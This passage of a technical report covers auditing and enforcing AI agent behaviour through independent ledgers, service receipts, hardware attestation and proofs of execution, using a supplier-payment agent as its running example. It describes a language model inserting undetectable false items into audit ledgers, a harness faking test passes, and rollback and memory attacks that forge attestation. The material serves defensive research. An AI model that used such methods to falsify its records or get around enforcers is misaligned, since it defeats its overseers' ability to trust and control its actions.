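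The runs with GPT-5.5 are better evidence because the team committed every rule and exemption before the first run. Step 6 flagged none of the 84 clean records. Step 5 reported omissions in 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, and the omissions were real. To check that the rules were not too lax, the team also compared 199 clean records with ledgers from different runs, and the comparison flagged every record.

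The result for the two harnesses added later depends on one correction. The scoring script, which the team had finalized in advance, misread one harness's database export and counted only 3 of its 8 omissions. The total of 52 uses a corrected reading.

### An informed attacker and a dishonest harness

Dai and colleagues next gave a DeepSeek model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger entries, and asked it to add one false item to each of 100 records without detection. It succeeded in all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine passage from the record, because the script checked only whether the ledger contained that text. The other 65 attempts used new text, and all failed.

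The team fixed this after the first 50 attempts by limiting how often a ledger item can match. The new version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness that the original version had passed. The fix is essential for payments because, under the single-use rule, a copy of a genuine approval could authorise a second transfer.

A harness can also deceive the model. In 14 runs, the team's code changed the output of a failing test to a pass before it reached the model or the harness's record. The proxy logged the false result because the harness sent it to the model. But the process that watched the computer had logged the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed, and it raised no alarm in 14 runs without tampering. A rule that allows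 a software release only after a passing test would therefore be unsafe if the enforcer checked only model traffic.

The ledger's operator could also falsify it. The model's provider keeps its own copies of calls, so the team retrieved the copies of all 708 calls in the 84 runs with GPT-5.5. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of calls. These also matched, but for the remaining calls the operator's ledger was the only outside record of the model's inputs and replies.

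All these results assume that the harness cannot write to the ledger or bypass the proxy. In the runs with GPT-5.5, the team enforced this by giving the harness a separate database account and blocking every network connection except the one to the proxy. In the earlier runs, the harness could have used the ledger's database account to insert false entries, though it never did.

### What the ledger would miss in the payment run

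Dai and colleagues tested programming tasks, not payments or approvals. Their ledger would leave important gaps for the supplier-payment agent:

- **Approvals.** The comparison does not check users' messages, because the ledger has no independent source for them. If the harness invented a chat message in which the manager approved a payment, the proxy would log it as part of an ordinary request to the model.
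- **Confidential reads.** The ledger includes programs started and files changed, but not files read, so it would miss the salary script's read, which Tether's tracing would show.
- **Payments.** The ledger contains the payment call that the model proposed and the result that the harness passed back. If the harness falsely reported that the payment had failed, both records could agree, and only the bank's records would show that the money had moved.

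### Servers, gateways and receipts

Other parties can fill these gaps because they take part in the event itself:

| Writer | What its record can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization server | Who approved which action | That the action took place |
| Mail gateway | The recipient, the attachment and the delivery | That someone approved the email, or what the agent had read before |
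| Bank or other tool provider | The calls it received and their outcome | Calls to anyone else |
| Model provider | The text the model received and produced | What the harness did with the model's reply |

Such records usually stay with the party that wrote them. A receipt scheme would let the agent's owner collect them. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes one called Sello, in which the service that receives a call signs a statement of what it received:

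1. The agent presents an authorization token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
2. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the call.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt for the owner and signs it with its own key.
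5. It publishes the receipt in a public log whose fingerprints independent witnesses also sign.
6. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the token, then checks and decrypts them.

The agent and its operator cannot forge a receipt without the service's signing key. If the bank used Sello, its receipt would show the 10:05 payment to Weber even if the harness had left it out. But it would not show the amount, because it contains only a hash of the call's input. To enforce a spending cap, the owner would need the bank to include the amount in one of the optional fields.

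A receipt is 467 bytes. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating one took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28 milliseconds, without network delays.

Receipts do not guarantee a complete history. A script that reads a local file calls no outside service, so nobody issues a receipt. The log's operator could also return ten receipts when there are twenty, and each of the ten would pass every check. Searching several logs makes such omissions harder to hide, and an owner who downloads a whole log no longer depends on its operator's search results.

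The main practical obstacle is that services have to take part. Figuera reports zero adoption of Sello in 2026 and acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. In most of the seven other receipt schemes in the paper, the agent's own platform or a proxy run by its operator signs the receipts, so services don't have to take part. These schemes are easier to introduce, but the operator could forge the receipts.

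Payment services may have a stronger incentive, since receipts help settle disputes. x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an extension to a web payment protocol in which the server signs its payment terms when it requests payment and a receipt when it delivers the service.

### When record-keepers work together

Two records help only if the same person cannot falsify both. In the email example by Zhao and colleagues, the agent's team, the identity team and the IT department each supply one of the three logs. That protects against a dishonest agent or a dishonest team. But all three groups work for the same firm, so its management could order them to change all the logs.

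Sardianos and colleagues conclude that no design can stop a dishonest record-keeper within a single organisation from falsifying records, but that records from a different organisation can expose the falsification by contradicting the false ones. Their proposed design therefore lets an investigator name a responsible party only if independent witnesses in separate organisations support the finding.

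Sello likewise needs at least one honest service. A bank that cooperated with the agent's operator could issue a validly signed receipt for a payment that never happened. Figuera suggests checking whether other services involved in the same action issued matching receipts. This would work for a purchase that involves a shop, a bank and a delivery company, but not for a transfer that only one bank handles.

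A bank can also issue a second receipt for an old event. Sello treats receipts as duplicates if they come from the same service and have the same token, action, input, output and time (to the second). A second receipt with a later time would not count as a duplicate, so the agent could appear to have paid twice. An enforcer would then overstate spending and might block a legitimate payment.

### Privacy and storage

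An independent record can expose confidential data. If the agent reads the salary file and sends it to the model, a proxy like the one in the *Hearsay* study copies the contents into the ledger. The firm has to protect that copy too.

Sello encrypts its receipts, but the public log still shows which service signed each one and which token it belongs to. Anyone who obtains the token can look up all its receipts and see which services the agent used, though not what it asked them to do.

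Sardianos and colleagues propose that each organisation publish only fingerprints of its log and disclose the contents under legal process. They point out that the EU AI Act's minimum retention period of six months is short compared with the time that intrusions can go unnoticed or lawsuits can take. Because the fingerprints are small, an organisation could keep them for years and delete the contents sooner. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second writer keep only the fields a decision needs. For the approval rule, these would be the approver, the payee, the amount and the time, but not the conversation.

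The space a ledger needs depends on how it handles repeated text. In the *Hearsay* study, the necessary contents came to 1.08 times the size of the harnesses' own records, but the ledger took up 2.78 times their size because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version.

### Using two records before a decision

The *Hearsay* study tests audits performed after a run. It does not test an enforcer or show that comparing records can stop an action in time. An enforcer that used two records would need a rule for handling disagreements between them.

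For safety, a policy should count an event that permits an action only if both records contain it, and an event that prohibits an action if either record does.

| Event | Count it if it appears in | To cause a wrongful permission, an attacker must |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Both records | Forge it in both |
| Confidential read | Either record | Remove it from both |
| Transfer, for the spending cap or the single-use rule | Either record | Remove it from both |

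Suppose the harness loses its record of the 10:05 payment to Weber, but the bank's record contains it. The enforcer counts the payment and blocks the second transfer at 10:20. If the harness records an approval that the authorization server never issued, the enforcer ignores it.

Requiring an approval to appear in both records causes more wrongful denials. Suppose each record independently loses 1 event in 100. A confidential read would be missing from both records only 1 time in 10,000, but about 2 in 100 genuine approvals would be missing from at least one. The second record helps less if the losses have a common cause, such as a shared network connection.

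This approach works only for events that both parties can record. The two records also need a shared identifier for each event. Without one, the enforcer might count a 600-euro payment twice or mistake two separate 600-euro payments for the same one.

Timing is another difficulty. The proxy in the *Hearsay* study delayed each call by about one millisecond. When the model proposes an action, the proxy has already logged that proposal and the earlier tool results that the harness sent to the model, so an enforcer could compare only the new items before allowing the action. Checking during a run should also avoid most of the early false alarms, because they concerned a final output that the harness never sent.

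Receipts may arrive too late for the enforcer to use. Figuera advises services to answer the agent at once and submit the receipt to the log in the background, so the agent could propose a second payment before the first receipt appears. The enforcer would have to either wait for the receipt or, as LEANGUARD does, count the payment as made as soon as it allows the call. To read the receipt, the enforcer would also need the owner's decryption key or a direct copy from the service.

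False alarms matter more at runtime than in an audit because each one can delay or block the agent's work. The repaired check that stopped copied passages also flagged about one in ten clean records from one harness, probably too many for routine use.

For some rules, an enforcer can rely on the independent record alone, without the comparison. A bank can apply a spending cap to its own list of transfers from an account, so omitting a payment from the harness's log doesn't change the total. The confidentiality rule is harder for an outside party to enforce because it requires records of both file reads and outgoing messages, and often no single party outside the harness has both.

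## What can trusted hardware and execution proofs attest?

When no outside party holds the whole history, a bank that receives the agent's payments has to rely on the firm's own enforcer. Trusted hardware can give the bank evidence of what code that enforcer runs. A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. It can also sign a statement of which code is running. On current servers, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do this for a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

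### Remote attestation, step by step

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes the usual protocol. If the bank wanted to check the firm's enforcer, it would work like this:

1. When the enforcer starts, the processor computes a hash of its code and configuration, including the rules. This hash is the measurement.
2. The bank sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before.
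3. The processor signs the measurement and the challenge with a key inside the chip. The result is the attestation report.
4. The bank checks that the signature leads back to the chip's manufacturer, that the measurement equals the value it expects for the approved enforcer, and that the challenge is the one it just sent. An old report would contain an old challenge.

This report does not mention the event log. To include it, the enforcer can combine the challenge with the log's latest fingerprint before the processor signs:

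report = Sign(measurement, H(challenge, latest fingerprint))

The enforcer also sends the bank the fingerprint, and the bank recomputes the hash H. If the log is a hash chain, the report then covers the entire log. Bicakci's design avoids requesting a new report for each record by having the protected program create a signing key at launch. The report certifies that key, and the program signs later records with it.

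| Claim | Does a valid report with the log's fingerprint establish it? |
|---|---|
| The approved enforcer started with the approved rules | Yes |
| That enforcer produced this log | Yes, if its keys are secret |
| The enforcer's code has no errors | No |
| Every payment and file read reached the enforcer | No |
| The approvals and tool results it received were true | No |
| The log includes everything from before the last restart | No |

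*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that a credential based on attestation identifies a running process but guarantees nothing about what it will do next. If the harness runs outside the protected environment and generates a false approval from the manager, the genuine enforcer will log and sign it.

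The bank also needs to know that it is connected to the machine that produced the report. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from relaying a legitimate server's report while the client sent its data to a different machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The same attack could presumably divert a harness's events to a false enforcer, leaving the real enforcer with a correctly attested log that lacks them.

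### An evidence bundle for a grant application

Bicakci applies attestation to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency keeps the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to them, but a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency used the model and rules it declared. The system therefore produces a signed bundle for each application. The last column of the table gives a possible equivalent for an enforcer.

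| Item in the bundle | What it covers | Equivalent for an enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the submitted file | The application as it arrived | A tool result or approval as it arrived |
| Hash of the cleaned text | The application without hidden content | The event after conversion into facts |
| Hash of the model's input | Instructions, scoring rules and cleaned text | The history and the proposed call |
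| Measurement and attestation report | The model, scoring rules, prompt template and software | The enforcer and its policy |
| Output and its hash | Scores and reasons | The decision and its reason |
| Outside timestamp | When the evidence existed | When the decision existed |

An auditor checks the report's signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved values. The agency signs this list and records it in a public log when adopting the policy, so the agency cannot later change which model counted as approved. The auditor then checks the output, the submitted file and the timestamp.

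These checks don't cover every step. The agency cleans the file outside the protected environment, so an auditor has to repeat the cleaning on the original. The agency may also maintain the list of approved values, which Bicakci considers a conflict of interest. If the firm in the payment example maintained its own list, the bank would learn only that the firm ran an enforcer it had approved itself.

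The bundle also doesn't show how many times the agency evaluated an application. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the agency could run the evaluation five times and keep only the bundle with the lowest score, which would still pass every check. The protected program could number its evaluations to expose the missing four, but only if nobody can reset the count.

### Restarting on an old history

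A trusted execution environment protects a program while it runs. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) points out that someone can replace the program's stored data with an older version, undetected, while the power is off. Encrypting and signing the data does not prevent this, because the older version was encrypted and signed too.

Suppose the enforcer saves its history after the manager's approval at 10:02 and again after the payment to Weber at 10:05. In a rollback attack, an administrator then stops the enforcer, restores the 10:02 copy and restarts it. The enforcer passes attestation because its code is unchanged, but it finds an unused approval and allows a second payment. In a forking attack, the administrator starts two enforcers from the 10:02 copy, and each allows one payment.

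A monotonic counter is a number that a program can increase but nobody can decrease or reset. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) describes how it reveals an old copy. Each time the program saves its data, it increases the counter and stores the new value with the data. After a restart, it compares the two:

| Time | What happens | Counter | Value in the saved history |
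|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The enforcer saves the approval | 41 | 41 |
| 10:05 | The enforcer saves the payment | 42 | 42 |
| 10:10 | The administrator restores the 10:02 copy | 42 | 41 |

The same paper describes two drawbacks. First, if the machine crashes after the counter increases but before the new value is saved, the values differ as they would after an attack, and the program cannot tell which happened. An enforcer that fails closed would then stop until someone resolved the mismatch. Second, the counter normally belongs to one machine, so the program cannot simply restart on another. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) addresses this by moving the counter's value with the program and stopping the program if the new machine does not load the value correctly.

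Hardware counters can also be slow. Those in Intel's SGX, which protects single programs, allow at most 20 increases a second and wear out with use, according to *Trust Management as a Service* (2020). That paper's system, PALÆMON, therefore doesn't increase the counter at every update. When it starts, it checks that its database version equals the counter, then increases the counter before accepting requests. The two must match again before it can restart. A second copy started from the same database would find a mismatch and exit, which prevents forking. PALÆMON would also refuse to restart after a crash that left the two values different.

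*Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) proposes periodically writing a hash of the current data to the trusted counter. An enforcer could write the latest hash of its log there. An attacker could still roll back any events since the last write, so the enforcer should write the hash before allowing a payment.

Several machines can also jointly keep the recent history. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) describes ROTE, a system that replaces the hardware counter with counters that a group of machines maintains by agreement. Keshavarzi and colleagues instead replicate the data itself across machines.

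Even when several machines keep copies of the history, a rollback can hide a saved event from the enforcer. Suppose there are three machines, and a payment counts as saved once two of them have it. Machines A and B save the payment, and then someone rolls A back to its state before the payment. If the enforcer asks A and C, it finds no record of the payment. A restarted machine must therefore recover recent data from the others before it answers. Keshavarzi and colleagues' algorithm, TEE-REX, includes such a recovery procedure and needs neither hardware counters nor durable storage. It tolerates rollbacks of any number of machines over time, as long as they don't happen too often.

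### Runtime proof of execution

Attestation identifies the enforcer's code, whereas Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, check the record of each run. The record has three parts:

- The contract states whom the agent acts for, which kinds of action it may take, which policy applies and for how long.
- The event stream is a signed, hash-chained history. Its entries include the gateway's decisions and hashes of each action's input and the change it made.
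- The replay context contains what someone needs to rerun the task, such as the model and policy versions, the tool descriptions, the random seeds and the outside data the agent received.

A program called the validator checks the record. Each check corresponds to a guarantee about the run itself:

| Guarantee about the run | What the validator checks in the record |
|---|---|
| Authorization: no action took effect without permission under the contract | A signed decision allowed the run while the contract was valid |
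| Path compliance: every action stayed within what the gateway allowed | Each action has an earlier signed gateway decision that covers it |
| No effect after a denial: denied branches of the run changed nothing | No entry that follows from a denial records a change |
| History integrity: the history is an unaltered record of what happened | The signatures, hashes and order are valid |
| Replayability: a rerun gives the same result and changes | The recorded inputs match the replay context |

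A record can pass every check even though the run broke a guarantee, for example if a payment never entered the record. Rhodes and Kang's soundness theorem limits the probability of such a false proof. In simplified form:

P(false proof) ≤ P(broken cryptography) + P(missing effect) + P(undeclared input) + P(clock error)

The first term is the chance that an attacker forges a signature or finds two pieces of data with the same hash. Good cryptography makes this chance negligible. The other three terms depend on how well the operator runs the system. The theorem also assumes that there is a single logical gateway and that no attacker has the signing keys of the gateway or of the recorder, which writes the history.

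Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that their theorem depends heavily on these assumptions, and describe the final step as essentially adding up the probabilities of the possible failures. If the agent can make payments by an unrecorded route at any time, the probability of a missing effect is 1 and the theorem gives no protection.

The proof also doesn't establish that the events the gateway used to apply a history-dependent policy actually happened. The validator checks that the gateway allowed the payment to Weber, but not that the manager approved it. If the recorded approval was false, a rerun uses it again and reaches the same wrong decision. *GraphFlow* (2026), a design for agent workflows, explicitly treats results from people, AI models and outside systems as recorded assumptions, and a replay reads them from the log instead of obtaining them again.

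### Giving the credentials to one component

Rhodes and Kang also prove a lemma that shows how to keep effects from going unrecorded. They call the component that carries out actions the effector. Every lasting change within a declared boundary has an earlier entry in the history if these conditions hold:

- Only the effector's credentials, such as passwords and keys, can make lasting changes within the boundary.
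- Before each change, the effector sends an event to the recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgment.
- No attacker has the recorder's signing key.

A change requires the effector's credentials, so the effector must have made it. The effector makes a change only after it receives an acknowledgment that nobody could have forged. Completeness therefore depends on who holds the credentials, which a firm can inspect more easily than every route an agent might take.

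For the supplier-payment agent, only the effector would hold the key to the bank account, and it would record each payment before calling the bank. If the bank then rejected the payment, that record could block a legitimate retry, as LEANGUARD's reservations can.

The lemma fails if someone copies the bank key into a script. It also assumes that the effector records each change before making it, which attestation could help ensure. A key store could release the bank key only to an effector with the expected measurement, so a modified effector that skips the recording step would never receive the key.

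Reading a file makes no lasting change, so the lemma does not cover confidential reads. The firm could extend the arrangement by giving only the effector access to confidential files and having it record each read before returning the contents. The firm must also block direct network connections, since uploads like the salary script's need no credentials.

Rhodes and Kang measured a prototype on a single machine, with 1,000 trials per workload. The checks and recording added about 2.7 milliseconds. A single action went from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, while a batch of 50 parallel actions went only from 61.2 to 63.9. A compressed history of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes. That excludes the outside data needed for a rerun, which could take 10 to 100 times as much space for an agent that reads long documents.

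The validator rejected every record in which the team had inserted an action without a gateway decision or changed, reordered or deleted entries. It accepted all the unmodified records. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that these results follow directly from the checks. In the bypass tests, the action was in the record but lacked a valid decision, so the tests did not cover unrecorded payments.

### Attacks on the hardware

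An attested log is only as reliable as the processor that signs the attestation reports. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams forged such reports or extracted the signing keys. Some used an interposer, a small circuit board inserted between the processor and a memory module.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built an interposer setup for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Because the same data at the same memory address always has the same encrypted form, they could observe memory traffic and extract attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as up to date. They could then sign reports for programs that ran without any hardware protection.

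In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 of parts to make a server silently discard selected writes to memory. The processor then reads old data as if it were current, because the encryption keeps data secret but does not show whether it is up to date. On Intel TDX, the team gave a virtual machine it controlled the measurement of a trusted one, and the system issued a valid attestation report for it. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

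DDRop in effect rolls back memory while the program is running, so a counter that the program checks only at startup would not reveal it. The discarded write could be an enforcer's record of a payment, although the team did not test that case.

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks outside the protection they offer. Intel kept to this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Both companies also responded to DDRop by saying that physical attacks are out of scope, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. After two earlier interposer attacks, Intel advised anyone relying on a platform to find out how well it is physically protected.

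The manufacturers had stated this limit before the attacks. But as Chuang and colleagues point out, many applications use trusted hardware so that users do not have to trust the machine's operator. The researchers expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption in current processors.

Other attacks need no physical access. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software attack that lets a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports on AMD servers, according to Tom's Hardware. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software attack with the same result. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret from which one generation of AMD processors derives its attestation keys. Manufacturers can respond to some attacks with new checks. AMD's firmware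 now tests for one kind of memory manipulation at startup and records in the attestation report that the test was completed.

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can invent a whole event history and sign it as if the approved enforcer had written it, and the forgery would pass all the bank's checks. Earlier anchors would still protect older entries but could not expose false new ones. An attested log therefore protects only against people who cannot break into the hardware, and the bank has to decide whether the machine's operator could break in.

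One defence is to accept reports only from machines in guarded locations. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that cloud providers' data centres are harder to attack, because the attacker has to install the interposer on the machine itself. Chuang and colleagues also describe lists of individual processors known to be in secure places. If a cloud provider hosts the firm's enforcer, this check can help protect the history from the firm's administrators, but the bank still has to trust the provider's staff. If the firm keeps the server in its own office, attestation gives the bank little protection against a dishonest firm.

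### Trust, cost and testing

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a program computed its output correctly, without revealing the program's inputs or relying on a chip manufacturer. Bicakci considers that such proofs currently require too much computation for large language models. Checking an enforcer's rules takes much less computation than running a model, so proofs of the enforcer's decisions may become practical sooner. These proofs would show that a decision follows from the recorded history, but not that the history is true.

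| Approach | Whom or what one must trust | Cost | Tested on running agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation, as in Bicakci's design | The chip manufacturer, its firmware, the verifier, whoever maintains the approved values and whoever guards the machine | Not measured | No, a design only |
| Monotonic counter | The counter's hardware | At least 50 milliseconds per increase with SGX | No, designed for general software |
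| Replicated history | Enough machines that still have recent data | Several machines and messages between them | No, a storage algorithm |
| Runtime proof of execution | The gateway, the recorder and the only holder of the credentials | About 2.7 milliseconds per run in a prototype | No, tested with constructed records |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system and the program it covers | Too high for large language models | No |

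The firm could start by restricting the bank key, which requires no special processor. Attestation is most useful after that, when the bank wants to confirm that the component holding the key is the one the firm described.
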